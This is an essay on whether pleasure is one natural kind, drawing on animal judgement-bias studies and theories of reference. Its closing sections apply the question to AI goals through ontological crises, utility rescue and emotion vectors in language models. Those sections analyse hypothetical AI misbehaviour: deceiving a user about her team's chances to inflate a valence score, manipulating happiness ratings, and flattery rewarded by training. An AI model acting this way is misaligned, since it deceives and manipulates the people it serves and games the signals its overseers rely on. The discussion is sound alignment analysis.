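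Neville, Nakagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Pharmacological manipulations of judgement bias*, asked whether drugs that change human moods have the same effect on judgement bias in rats, sheep, pigs, chickens and dogs. The average effect across 557 results was 0.24, which was not statistically significant. It rose to a significant 0.39 when they kept only the ambiguous cue with the largest effect for each drug, but choosing a cue after seeing the results tends to exaggerate the effect. Antidepressants that act on the noradrenaline system made animals more pessimistic, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

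The test's most important limit for the study of pleasure is that it seems better at detecting bad moods. Neville and colleagues found larger effects for drugs expected to cause anxiety or low mood than for drugs expected to relieve them. People's scores on a version of the test correlate with their own reports of anxiety and negative feeling. This correlation is valuable, but it mainly supports the test as a measure of displeasure.

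Checking that the test measures valence is also circular, because researchers must already know which treatment makes an animal feel better. To decide this, Lagisz and colleagues relied first on what each study had predicted, and then on whether animals work to obtain something or to avoid it. Agreement between the test and the treatments shows that things animals seek also make them act more optimistically. This is a real discovery about how behaviours cluster, of the sort Boyd's account requires, but treating it as evidence about valence assumes that what animals seek is pleasant.

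*Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* offers an explanation that doesn't involve mood. After training, an animal responds most strongly to a cue near the rewarded one, and less to cues further away. A treatment might move this peak, changing the response to the middle cue. One could check this by testing cues on the far side of the rewarded one. An animal that had become generally hopeful should respond to these at least as readily as before, while an animal whose peak had moved towards the middle should respond less.

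### Bees, flies and worms

In 2011 Melissa Bateson and colleagues adapted the test for honeybees. They taught the bees that one mixture of smells came with sugar and another with bitter quinine, then shook some of them for a minute to simulate an attack on the hive. The shaken bees were less likely to extend their mouthparts for in-between mixtures that resembled the quinine one. Clint Perry, Luigi Baciadonna and Lars Chittka produced the opposite effect in bumblebees in 2016. Bees that had just had an unexpected drop of sugar water flew faster to an ambiguous flower and resumed feeding sooner after a simulated attack. A drug that blocks dopamine removed both effects of the sugar water.

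The sugar changed how the bees responded to a threat as well as to food, so it did more than excite one feeding reflex. Bumblebees also weigh sweetness against heat. Matilda Gibbons and colleagues found that they avoid an uncomfortably hot feeder when an equally sweet cool one is available, but put up with the heat for sweeter sugar. As with a rat choosing between play and food, though, the bee's brain may compare heat and sweetness only when it makes the choice.

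Fruit flies' responses to a threat can outlast the threat. When William Gibson, David Anderson and colleagues repeatedly passed a shadow over hungry flies at a patch of food, the flies scattered, and they took longer to return the more often the shadow had passed. Flies also have separate sets of dopamine neurons that signal reward and punishment. By switching on one set or the other while a fly smells an odour, researchers can teach it to approach or avoid that odour later.

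The nematode worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and normally crawls towards diacetyl, a chemical that smells of butter, and away from certain other odours. In 1997 Emily Troemel, Bruce Kimmel and Cornelia Bargmann engineered worms that detected diacetyl only with a neuron that usually triggers avoidance. These worms avoided it. In this case the response depended on which neuron detected the smell, as in Mohanta and Tye's "labeled lines", so a worm didn't need to register diacetyl as good in order to approach it.

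Bacteria swim towards sugar without any neurons, so if approach were enough for felt pleasure, bacteria would feel it. Approach is an unreliable sign of pleasure even in people and rats, as anger and the dopamine experiments show. The honeybee and bumblebee results are better evidence of something like valence, because one event changed how the bees responded to different things. These results show a state that functions like a mood, but the experiments with unseen faces suggest that such a state need not be felt.

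### Likeness and common descent

Suppose that bees, mice and people all have a state that makes them more optimistic after good events. Bees and mammals may have inherited it from their last common ancestor, which lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably a simple, worm-like creature. Or they may have evolved it separately, as bats and birds evolved wings. Separate evolution would not be surprising, since a good–bad dimension is useful to every animal that moves.

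Insects and mammals both have dopamine, but this does not settle the matter either, because an old chemical can take on new functions. Evidence for inheritance has to come from shared details that the function does not require, and from similarities that are greater between more closely related species. Jacob Steiner, Berridge and colleagues found similarities of this second kind in 2001, when they compared the facial reactions of human babies to tastes with those of eleven other primates. Great apes reacted most like the babies, and monkeys more distantly related to us reacted less like them. For judgement bias, Lagisz and colleagues found that relatedness between species explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in results, but with so few studies per species they could easily have missed a pattern.

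A 2025 study of mice and people comes closer to identifying shared details in the brain. Isaac Kauvar, Karl Deisseroth and colleagues puffed air at the eyes of mice and of hospital patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. In both species, a quick burst of activity spread across the brain, followed by slower, persistent activity. Both also kept closing their eyes after the first blink, and the patients found the puffs unpleasant. Ketamine left the quick burst and the first blink largely intact, but it shortened the slower activity and reduced the protective eye closing that followed the blink. The patients also found the puffs less unpleasant.

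Two species are unlikely to have separately evolved the same two-stage response, with the same drug interrupting the same stage in each, so common descent is the better explanation. Because people's reports changed along with the slower stage, that stage probably contributes to how the puff feels. But the experiment used only one stimulus, an unpleasant one. A pleasant stroke might produce the same lasting pattern, which would then be a feature of emotion in general, not of displeasure specifically. The experiment also did not test whether mice and people share a mechanism for pleasure.

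### What universality can settle

The cross-cultural and animal findings are most relevant to whether valence has a common function. People everywhere seem to distinguish good from bad, and several very different animals become more cautious after bad events or bolder after good ones. But many mechanisms could perform this function, so the evidence does not show that the same felt or neural property occurs wherever the behaviour does. Miyamoto's results are the most relevant to whether pleasure and displeasure lie on one scale, but they depend on what people are willing to report.

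Hardly any of this work tests whether different pleasures resemble one another, because most of it, like most brain imaging, contrasts good with bad. The judgement-bias test could help answer that question. Rafal Rygula and colleagues reported in 2012 that rats which chirped more when tickled were more optimistic afterwards, and bumblebees also become more optimistic after an unexpected taste of sugar. Researchers could give one species several pleasures, such as sugar, tickling and a warm nest, and use the animals' choices to make them equally attractive. If valence is a single quantity, equally attractive pleasures that differ in no other relevant way should make the animals about equally optimistic. A drug that blocks opioids would then help show whether sugar and tickling cause optimism through the same mechanism.

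## What "pleasure" refers to if valence is several properties

Nobody has yet shown that a sweet drink, a tickle and a warm nest please an animal in the same way. Hedonists, who hold that pleasure alone is good in itself, faced a version of this problem long before anyone could test it. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared the pleasures of quenching a fierce thirst, hearing music, solving a hard problem and knowing that one's child is happy, and found no distinctive quality that they share. Philosophers call this the heterogeneity problem. If hedonists cannot say what pleasures have in common, it is unclear what they are calling good in itself.

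### Three standard answers

One of the main replies that Broi describes in *From the Heterogeneity Problem to a Natural-Kind Approach to Pleasure* is that every pleasure contains the same feeling, as G. E. Moore thought. A warm bath would then involve warmth plus this feeling, and winning a game would involve excitement plus the same feeling. One objection is that people can't pick this feeling out. Ben Bramble answers that it occurs in tiny amounts scattered through an experience, each too faint to notice. Broi points out that people also fail to notice other parts of their experiences. The flavour of a strawberry combines taste and smell, but nobody can separate the two by attention alone, and people who are losing their sense of smell often complain first that they can't taste things. So a hidden common feeling is possible, but on Bramble's account introspection could never confirm it.

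Others hold that pleasures share only our attitude to them. Chris Heathwood explains pleasure by desire, and Parfit came to explain it by liking. On these views, the smell of the sea and the warmth of the sun need have nothing in common except that someone on the beach wants or likes each for itself. This explains why people pursue pleasure. If pleasure is only a feeling, it is harder to explain why anyone should want that feeling more than another. But explaining pleasure by our attitudes seems to get the order of explanation wrong, since people usually want a bath to continue because it is pleasant.

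Bramble objects to attitude theories on the grounds that some feelings are unpleasant although we don't notice them. Daniel Haybron describes someone whose refrigerator whines all day. He stops noticing the noise, and realises only when it ends that it has given him a headache and spoiled his afternoon. Bramble argues that nobody can dislike an experience without being aware of it. Heathwood replies that weak awareness is enough, and Broi sees no reason why an attitude should need prior awareness.

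The remaining answer is that pleasantness is a dimension of experience. Shelly Kagan compares it to loudness, and Roger Crisp to colour. Red and blue are both colours, but nobody could remove the blueness from a blue patch and leave plain colour behind. On this view, pleasures can differ greatly overall but must feel alike in one respect. Philosophers disagree about whether they do. Ole Martin Moen suggests that they share "a certain kind of positive buzz", while David Bain and Michael Brady think a good theory should explain why pleasures share no such quality.

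Broi concludes that introspection cannot settle whether pleasure is a separate feeling, which could in principle occur alone, or a dimension like loudness, which could not. Paying attention to a bath may tell you how pleasant it is, but not whether that pleasantness could exist without the rest of the experience.

### Pleasure as a kind to discover

Broi proposes investigating pleasure as chemists investigated water. People knew that water was transparent and drinkable long before anyone found that its composition, H₂O, explains these properties. Pleasures are conscious, feel a certain way, make us want them to continue, lead us to judge their causes good and seem worth having. On this approach, researchers would look for a mechanism that explains why these properties occur together, as Boyd's account of natural kinds requires, instead of choosing one as the essence and trying to derive the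 others from it.

Many pleasures activate the same brain areas, and Broi takes this as evidence that pleasure is a single kind. The evidence is weaker than he suggests, because one area can contain many kinds of neuron. He accepts that pleasure may not be a natural kind, and says that if it isn't, this would cast doubt on hedonism and on classical utilitarianism, which tells us to produce the greatest balance of pleasure over displeasure. Philosophers could then look for neighbouring kinds that overlap with pleasure and explain why it had seemed to be a natural kind.

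Pleasure could be several properties in two ways. Different pleasures might have different mechanisms, with the pleasure of a bath depending on one and the pleasure of winning on another, just as some pieces of jade are nephrite and others are jadeite. Or each pleasure might have several parts that usually occur together but can separate, as liking and wanting do in rats.

It may also be unclear whether pleasure is one property or several. Taylor, in *Emotions, Concepts and the Indeterminacy of Natural Kinds*, argues that Boyd's account does not say how many properties the members of a kind must share, or how finely to describe them. For example, Edouard Machery and Dan Weiskopf agree that people store all their concepts in long-term memory. Weiskopf counts this as a property that concepts share, while Machery objects that different sorts of concept are probably stored according to different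 rules. Two neuroscientists might likewise agree on every fact about the brain's opioid hotspots and disagree about whether they form one mechanism. If the science does find several properties by any reasonable standard, we need to know what the word "pleasure" has been referring to.

### How words get their referents

On the descriptive theory, a word refers to whatever fits the description that its users associate with it. David Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, gave this theory its standard form, building on Frank Ramsey and Rudolf Carnap:

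term = the one thing x such that T(x)

Here T is a set of claims with the term replaced by x. *Theory-Dependent Terms* (Papineau, 1996) gives the example of "atom". The claims are that atoms are the smallest parts of matter that chemical means can separate, that they differ from element to element, and that they combine in simple whole-number ratios. Chemists had to discover that something fits all three. If nothing had fit them, or if several different things had, "atom" would have referred to nothing.

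Suppose "pleasure" refers to whatever feels good, makes us want more and makes us return to its causes. If one brain process makes things feel good and another makes us return to them, nothing fits the whole description, so the word refers to nothing. On a looser version of this theory, the word refers to whatever fits the description best.

Nothing settles exactly which claims belong in T. Papineau argues that this usually does no harm, because the possible definitions pick out the same thing. When they don't, it can be indeterminate what the word refers to, and he recommends tightening the definition.

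On the causal theory, people attach a word to some samples, and the word then refers to anything of the same nature, whatever they believe about it. Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, imagined a planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. He argued that our word "water" does not refer to that liquid. Similarly, a child who learns the word "pleasure" from sweets, hugs and games would refer to whatever nature these share, even if everyone's theory of it is wrong. But this requires the samples to share a nature, and because they share many properties, the theory also needs a way to determine which of them the word refers to.

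Hao writes in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* that descriptive theories have trouble explaining how a word keeps its referent when scientists change their minds, and that critics say the causal theory makes reference too easy. For example, eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. Papineau complains that the causal theory threatens to make "phlogiston" refer to air without oxygen, though it refers to nothing. Hao defends a mixture of the two theories, in which a description of how something causes certain effects, including the experimental conditions, fixes the referent.

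### When a kind splits

Some words survive changes in science. Geneticists talked about genes before anyone knew what genes were made of, and Kitcher (1982) used this history to support the idea that scientists come to better understand what they had been talking about all along.

"Diabetes" once covered any condition in which people pass a great deal of urine. Doctors later found that it covered two unrelated diseases. In diabetes mellitus, the body does not make or use insulin properly. In diabetes insipidus, it lacks, or does not respond to, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water. On its own, the word now means diabetes mellitus, which is much more common.

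With "mass", the split ran through every object. Newtonian physicists believed that a body's mass is the same for all observers and that its momentum is its mass times its velocity. According to Einstein's theory of special relativity, no quantity has both properties. A body's rest mass, m, is the same for all observers. Its relativistic mass gives the momentum when multiplied by the velocity v, but it depends on how fast the body is moving relative to the observer:

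relativistic mass = m / √(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light. A body with a rest mass of 1 kg has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kg at 60 per cent of the speed of light. At motorway speeds, the two differ by about five parts in a thousand trillion, so Newtonians had no chance of noticing.

Hartry Field argued in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that Newtonians' "mass" did not determinately refer to either quantity but partially referred to both, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998) explains. On this approach, a Newtonian's sentence is true if it is true of both quantities and false if it is false of both. "A lorry has more mass than the bicycle beside it" is therefore true, but "Mass is the same for all observers" is neither true nor false, because it is true only of rest mass.

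Christina McLeish later proposed a version based on "or" instead of "and". Thorsteinsson (2017), in *Making Full Use of Heterogeneous Reference Potential*, thinks this leads to a deeply confused account of meaning. If a sentence needed to be true of only one of the two quantities, "mass is the same for all observers" and its denial would both be true. Thorsteinsson prefers to develop Kitcher's view that a word's reference can be fixed in more than one way, though he notes that historians then tend to choose with hindsight which beliefs fixed the reference.

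### Pain as a precedent

Researchers have studied the mechanisms of pain for much longer than those of pleasure, and the philosopher Jennifer Corns thinks their findings show that pain is not a natural kind. In *Why pain is not a natural kind* (Corns 2017), she counts a kind as natural to the degree that scientists can usefully refer to it in explanations and predictions. She argues that every pain results from many mechanisms, including those for memory and thought, and that they combine differently each time. For example, aspirin often relieves a headache because it acts on inflammation, but sometimes does nothing because other mechanisms matter more in that headache. If she is right, scientists will always learn more by generalising about the mechanisms than about pains.

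In *Promiscuous Kinds and Individual Minds* (Corns 2023), Corns calls pain a promiscuous kind, meaning a category that is as useful as any for some purposes, such as explaining everyday behaviour, but not for any scientific ones. She concludes that scientists should stop using "pain" in their generalisations and that everyone else should keep it, but not that pains are unreal. Some critics reply that the word could not survive in everyday life if scientists gave it up, but Corns argues in *Pain eliminativism* that dropping a term from science never entails dropping it altogether.

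Matthew Fulkerson objects that differences between pains do not matter if pains of each type have enough in common to support generalisations. Corns replies that nobody has identified common properties that support generalisations better than the mechanisms do. This is a high standard, since a doctor can predict that a patient in severe pain will probably sleep badly without knowing which mechanisms are involved. A scientist might reasonably want to study that relationship.

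Pleasure may meet this standard better than pain does, at least for sweet tastes, where altering a few small sites in a rat's brain has predictable effects. But hedonists can make most use of Corns's distinction between being real and being a natural kind. She holds that even a distinctive feel would not make pain a natural kind, since eating an orange may feel a certain way without being a useful subject for scientific generalisation. By the same reasoning, pleasures could share a feel that is real and matters to people, even if neuroscientists never find a single mechanism for it.

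### Five things the word could refer to

One answer is that "pleasure" refers to nothing, as "phlogiston" does. This follows from the strict descriptive theory if people have always used the word to mean one thing that feels good, drives behaviour and makes life worth living, and no such thing exists. Hedonism would then be no truer than a theory of health based on phlogiston. But the strict theory is hard to accept if it implies that a word refers to nothing whenever some of our beliefs about its referent are false. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, if every claim in a theory helped to define its terms, all the terms of a replaced theory would fail to refer. Calling a bath pleasant also describes something that happens, and someone who rejected the word would need another way to describe it.

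Alternatively, the word may refer to the dominant property, the one behind most of what people call pleasure. "Diabetes" ended up meaning the more common disease, and the causal theory gives this answer some support if most of the examples from which people learn the word share one nature. The best current candidate is probably Berridge's liking, which Broi says researchers often take to produce the pleasant experience. But on this answer, if liking depends on opioid signals and a team's win turned out not to trigger them, a fan who felt wonderful after the win would not be feeling pleasure. It is also unclear whether the dominant property is the most common one, the strongest or the one that most influences how people use the word.

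On Field's model, "pleasure" refers partly to each property, which explains why people have used the word successfully. In a warm bath, liking, wanting and a pleasant feeling normally occur together, so it makes no practical difference which of them the word means, just as it makes no practical difference at low speeds whether "mass" means rest mass or relativistic mass. But this answer is a serious problem for hedonists, who claim that pleasure alone is good in itself.

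1. If the word means A, the claim is that A is good and nothing else is.
2. If the word means B, the claim is that B is good and nothing else is.
3. These claims contradict each other, since A and B are different properties, so at most one of them is true.
4. On Field's approach a sentence is true only if it is true of every partial referent.
5. The hedonist's claim is therefore never true, and at best it is neither true nor false.

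A hedonist could say that A and B together are what is good, but that is a new theory with two goods. Papineau's remedy, tightening the definition, is also harder to apply here than in physics. Physicists could switch to "rest mass" and restate every old result without losing anything. A hedonist who chooses A over B is deciding what makes a life go well, and a convention about words can't justify that decision.

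A hedonist may prefer to say that "pleasure" refers to whatever feels pleasant, however the brain produces it. The best argument for this answer is Saul Kripke's contrast between heat and pain. Something could give us the sensation of heat without being hot, but anything that feels like pain is pain. If pleasure is like pain in this respect, no discovery about mechanisms could show that someone who feels pleasure is not having any. The answer also fits the meaning that "valence" has had here. Its weakness is the heterogeneity problem. The answer gives "pleasure" one referent only if pleasant experiences feel alike in some respect, and Broi's argument suggests that introspection can't show that they do. If they don't, we probably group them together because we respond to them in the same way, which turns this into an attitude theory.

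Finally, "pleasure" might refer to a role in guiding behaviour, such as making a creature keep doing something and seek it again. On the descriptive theory, "pleasure" refers to the brain process that plays this role, which is a problem if several processes do. On the role theory, a creature has pleasure whenever some process in it plays the role, so a rat, a person and an octopus could all have pleasure in the same sense. One problem is that bacteria also keep swimming towards sugar, so they might count as having pleasure too. Another is that a hedonist would have to explain why being moved to do something again is good in itself.

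### Two patients

The answers give different results for people who have some of the usual parts of pleasure or displeasure without the others. Maya is addicted to a drug that she no longer enjoys, but she still craves it and goes to great lengths to get it. Broi mentions addiction as a case of wanting without liking. Paul, who is on morphine after an operation, says that the wound still hurts but that he doesn't mind, as some patients on opioids do. The question is whether he has the displeasure that makes a life worse, which hedonists call "pain".

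| What "pleasure" and "displeasure" refer to | Does Maya get pleasure? | Does Paul have displeasure? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No, and neither does anyone else | No, and he would have none without the morphine |
| The dominant property | No if it is liking, yes if it is wanting | Yes if it is the sensation of hurting, no if it is minding |
| Several properties, each in part | Neither true nor false | Neither true nor false |
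| Whatever feels pleasant or unpleasant | No | No, if he describes his experience correctly |
| A role in guiding behaviour | Yes, if the role is to make her seek the drug | No, if he no longer tries to end the pain |

Only the answer based on feeling gives the result most people would expect for both patients without a further choice. Maya's doctor would not tell her that she is enjoying herself, and Paul's nurse would not treat him as if he were suffering. This is only moderate evidence for the answer, because these expectations probably come from thinking of pleasure as a feeling.

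Maya seeks the drug but doesn't savour it, so a defender of the role answer could refine the role and say that pleasure is what makes a creature prolong an experience while having it. Heathwood could similarly refine the appeal to desire by saying that Maya wants the drug but doesn't want the flat experience for its own sake. These refinements handle Maya's case, but each time we refine the role to get a case right, we rely on a prior view of who is enjoying themselves.

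Partial reference works badly here, though not for baths, because someone has to decide whether to treat Paul's pain, and an answer of "neither true nor false" gives the nurse no guidance. She could ask him separately how much the wound hurts and how much it bothers him, as a good nurse probably would. His answers would describe his condition fully, but a hedonist must still say which of them bears on how well he is doing.

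### Several goods and their weights

A hedonist can consistently accept that pleasure is several properties and say that each is good in itself, but she then needs to explain why her list leaves out friendship and knowledge. She can say that nothing is good for a person unless it affects how their life feels to them. This excludes a friendship that makes no difference to anyone's experience, but it doesn't exclude the experience of understanding a proof, which someone might value even when it isn't pleasant. To exclude that too, she still has to explain what makes pleasant experiences special.

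The philosopher Ivar Labukt proposes that pleasant experiences are united by a special value of their own, which is not identical to any natural property. This would explain why they form a group even if they have nothing else in common. But it makes the claim that pleasure is good nearly trivial, and Broi rejects the view because he thinks an experience's value must at least depend on its natural properties.

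If there are several goods, the hedonist also needs weights to compare them. Suppose that a bath contains 6 units of A and 2 of B, and that a win contains 2 of A and 5 of B. With equal weights, the bath scores 8 and the win 7. If B counts double, the bath scores 10 and the win 12. The win scores higher whenever a unit of B is worth more than 1⅓ units of A. Equal weights aren't neutral, because their effect depends on the units. If researchers halved the unit in which they measure B, every figure for B would double, and the win would score higher although neither experience had changed.

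A person's own choices could supply the weights. If Maya would give up two units of A for one of B, B counts twice as much as A for her. But Maya's current choices reflect her craving, so they would give wanting a large weight. The hedonist could instead use the choices Maya would make if she were well informed and free of the craving. Those choices would also show how much Maya values friendship and knowledge, and the hedonist would have no good reason to consider only the ones about A and B. Considering them all would in effect make the hedonist a preference theorist, who holds that a good life is one in which people get what they want.

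People could instead compare how pleasant the bath and the win feel. If they can do this reliably, and the comparison is not just another report of which they would choose, then pleasures probably share a felt dimension. The hedonist would no longer need to weight A against B, because that dimension would be the good and A and B would only contribute to it.

The remaining option is to weigh the different goods by moral judgement. Philosophers who think that knowledge, friendship and pleasure are all good already have to do this, so a hedonist with several goods is no worse off than they are. But she loses one of hedonism's main attractions, that a single quantity would settle such comparisons.

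She could also do without exact weights. A bath with 6 units of A and 2 of B is better than one with 5 and 1 on any positive weights. For the bath and the win, she could say that neither is better if reasonable weights for B lie on both sides of 1⅓. This is coherent, but it leaves many comparisons undecided. Displeasure would add to the problem if it also turns out to be several properties, since each would need a weight against every kind of pleasure. No weight would help with a component such as a fall in free energy, because its lifetime total would depend only on the person's free energy at the start and end of life.

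## Hedonic goals for an AI whose model of the mind changes

An AI system that acts on a hedonic goal has to weigh liking against wanting somehow, even though a hedonist can leave the question open. Suppose engineers build a system whose model of the mind has one variable for pleasure, and tell it to increase people's pleasure. The system then learns more neuroscience and adopts a model with separate variables for liking and wanting. The new model predicts people's behaviour better, but it no longer contains the quantity the system was told to increase.

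Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis. An ontology here is the set of things and states in a model of the world. One of his examples is an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. It works out the temperature from the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it can no longer work out the temperature in the old way, so it cannot tell which actions serve its goal.

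### Translating a goal from one model to another

De Blanc writes the goal as a utility function U, which gives a number to every state in the old model. After the change, the agent needs a number for every state in the new one. He gets it from a map φ (the Greek letter phi), which takes each new state back to the old model:

utility of a new state = U(φ(new state))

The map can divide a new state between several old ones. If it assigns half of a new state to an old state worth 1 and half to one worth 0, the new state is worth 0.5.

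De Blanc chooses φ together with a second map, from the old model to the new, so that each model can stand in for the other as well as possible. φ translates a state of the new model into the old one, the old model predicts what an action will do, and the second map translates the prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. He requires the same in the other direction, and he wants both models to predict similar observations. A program adds up the mismatches and searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

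De Blanc tried this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five. The search gave different answers from different starting points, and he kept the best of ten runs. In that run, the ends of the new corridor correspond to the ends of the old one, and the new middle location corresponds about equally to the old second and third locations. The agent therefore still goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

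If the goal had been to stand at the second location from the left, the same map would give the new second location a utility of 1 and the middle one about 0.5. That seems reasonable for a corridor, but for a more important goal it would be a compromise that nobody had chosen.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and it would take too long to compute for large ones. Another drawback for pleasure is that the method takes into account only how well the models predict. He requires the map to depend on the structure of the two models and not on the names of the states, so labeling a variable "pleasure" would have no effect on the map. The best map would probably link that variable to wanting if the old model used it mostly to predict what people buy and do, and to liking if the model used it mostly to predict smiles and happiness ratings.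 The system's goal would then depend on which data its makers happened to use, even if they had never considered whether craving is good for anyone.

### Rescuing a utility function

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, an article in an online encyclopedia, argues that if X turns out to consist of Y, we should by default feel about Y as we felt about X. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. The article recommends that they go on valuing warmth, which they now know to be this motion, rather than conclude that heat doesn't exist and that they have nothing left to value. It applies the same reasoning to a real case, happiness, and argues that discovering that happiness consists of neurons firing is no reason to stop caring about it.

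This is advice about what to value, and consistency alone doesn't require anyone to follow it. An agent that had dropped all concern for warmth would be as consistent as one that valued moving particles. The article appeals instead to people who haven't made up their minds and would probably rather keep their values than lose them.

The default rule works well if pleasure turns out to be one thing. If it turns out to be two things, liking and wanting, it is more like a case the article covers only briefly, in which people had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one thing. They might go on valuing both or change their minds about one. The article leaves both options open, so its main advice to the AI in this case would be not to give up on pleasure altogether.

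Arbital is more helpful about values that rest on a false theory. People once thought that heat was a fluid called caloric. Arbital suggests that someone who had decided caloric was what made warmth good should respond to modern physics by going back to their original feeling about warmth and starting again from there, rather than looking for the nearest thing to caloric, which might be electricity. Similarly, engineers who told an AI to raise dopamine because they thought it was the brain's pleasure chemical would want it to go back to their concern for pleasure rather than look for whatever most resembles dopamine.

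### Three options and three mappings

Suppose the AI can do one of three things for someone, with these effects on liking (L) and wanting (W):

| Option | Adds to L | Adds to W | Total if pleasure means L + W |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

If the AI maps pleasure to liking (L), it chooses A. If it maps pleasure to wanting (W), it chooses B, and the person craves something without enjoying it any more than before. If it maps pleasure to the sum of the two, it chooses C. The old model gives no reason to prefer one of these mappings, because L and W nearly always rose and fell together in the situations it was built to describe.

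This ambiguity does little harm in weak systems. An AI that can only recommend films will mostly recommend ones that people both want to see and enjoy, whichever mapping it uses. A more powerful system can choose from many more options, including ones that raise one quantity enormously and leave the other alone, like the drug that Maya craves but no longer enjoys.

The same thing can happen when pleasure is defined by a precise formula. Suppose the AI uses Pattisapu and colleagues' formula, utility minus expected utility, which gave the football fan +0.69 for a win she had thought as likely as a loss. An AI that could only buy her a ticket would do her no harm by following this formula. If it could also convince her beforehand that her team was certain to lose, the win would give her +1.39. If it then made her dread defeat, lowering her preference probability for losing from 0.2 to 0.001,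 the win would give her about +6.9, ten times the original figure.

In this simple version, only the result of the match counts, so a week of dread makes no difference. Because someone with accurate expectations has an average valence of zero, the AI would have to keep misleading her to hold her average above zero. The formula fits ordinary wins and losses fairly well, but an optimiser looks for the highest value it can reach, and that may be in a case where the formula doesn't match the feeling.

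### Four remedies

As one remedy, De Blanc suggests that programmers could define the goal in a model they understand and, before anyone switches the system on, have it translate the goal into all the other models it might adopt. The programmers could then inspect some of the translations. But they would have to anticipate the new models, and they might build in the mistakes of their time. Careful engineers in 1980, for example, might have followed Wise and mapped pleasure to dopamine, which would lead their AI to increase wanting and choose B.

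Another approach is to have the AI keep several mappings and ask people when the mappings disagree. Let p be the probability that pleasure means liking, and 1 − p the probability that it means wanting. The expected gains are 3p for A, 4(1 − p) for B and 2.5 for C. The AI chooses A if p is above about 0.83, B if p is below 0.375, and C in between. Option C is a sensible hedge, but the AI's choice depends on the units in which researchers measure L and W, as the hedonist's comparison of the bath and the win did.

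Asking people avoids some of this, but Maya might ask for the drug. A system that can change what people expect can probably change their answers too. If "pleasure" refers partly to liking and partly to wanting, there is no correct mapping for the AI to be uncertain about, so people would be making a decision rather than reporting a fact. That is still a reason to ask them, since it is better for them to decide than for a search program to do so by accident.

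Engineers could also define the goal by its role, as whatever state makes people prolong an experience and return to it. Any good model of the mind must contain something that explains this behaviour, so the definition should still apply if the model changes. But liking and wanting both help to explain why people return, so the definition would again be ambiguous between them.

An extreme version defines the goal by what the AI observes, such as the happiness ratings it receives. The possible observations stay the same whatever model the AI adopts, so the crisis never arises. De Blanc rejects this approach because people care about changes in the world, and an agent may try to manipulate a signal that merely stands in for those changes. For example, the AI might do best by getting people to give the highest rating whether or not they are happy.

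The last remedy is to leave hedonic words out of the goal and tell the AI to follow people's instructions or satisfy their preferences. This avoids defining pleasure, but "preference" is also a word about the mind. Arbital lists wanting among the concepts that may need rescuing, because people want different things at different times and experiments can expose circular preferences. An AI that only followed instructions would have no reason to care about the pain of a newborn or a dog, since neither can instruct it.

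Asking people is probably the best of these, as long as they can correct the system afterwards and it does nothing irreversible in the meantime. The others work best as supplements. For example, a fixed mapping could rule out options that are bad on every plausible account of pleasure.

### What AI companies say about wellbeing

AI companies' published documents avoid the exact form of de Blanc's problem because they guide models in ordinary language rather than with a utility function. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the character and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models. They want Claude to consider a user's "long-term flourishing" as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic.

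They also describe, in everyday terms, something close to the distinction between liking and wanting. People go back to a good friend because the friend adds something to their lives, not because they feel compelled to, and Claude should be engaging only in that way. A chatbot that Maya couldn't stop using but didn't enjoy would fail this standard.

When Askell and colleagues use an ethical word such as "goodness" without explanation, they mean whatever it normally means, and they don't want Claude to settle its definition before acting. They also want Claude to ask for clarification when a request is truly ambiguous, and not to undermine legitimate human efforts to correct it. This approach is sensible for a system that mostly handles one request at a time. But if ordinary use leaves it unclear whether "wellbeing" covers liking, wanting or something else, it will be unclear to the model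 too, and this will matter more as systems take on larger tasks with less supervision.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also consists of rules and defaults in plain language. One risk it lists is that the assistant misunderstands the task and pursues the wrong objective, for example by deleting all the files when a user asks it to clean up their desktop. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company wants responses to benefit the user and does not want to optimise them for revenue or for time on site that doesn't benefit the user.

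Stating an AI's goals in ordinary language does not entirely remove strong optimisation, because companies also train models partly on numerical scores for their answers. If a score reflects how much people liked an answer at the time, training can reward flattery, which Askell and colleagues want Claude to avoid.

### Valence representations in language models

Even if everyone agreed that "pleasure" should mean liking, engineers would still have to find liking in the AI's model of the world. The standard example is an AI whose goal is to make diamonds. LessWrong's *Ontology identification* measures the amount of diamond by counting carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and notes that the AI's representation of carbon atoms may still change. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* adds that we might know exactly what diamonds are and still not know where to find them in the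 AI's model.

Researchers have made some progress in finding where language models represent emotions. These models process text in short pieces called tokens, and each layer of the model represents each token as a long list of numbers. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each emotion, they averaged these lists across its stories, subtracted the average for all the emotions, and removed patterns that appeared in emotionally neutral text. The result is an emotion vector, a direction in the model's internal states associated with that emotion.

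The main dimension along which the 171 vectors differed accounted for 26 per cent of the variation and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, positions on this dimension correlated with the pleasantness ratings at 0.81. The second dimension accounted for 15 per cent of the variation and correlated with the arousal ratings at 0.66. The emotions therefore formed something like Russell's circle.

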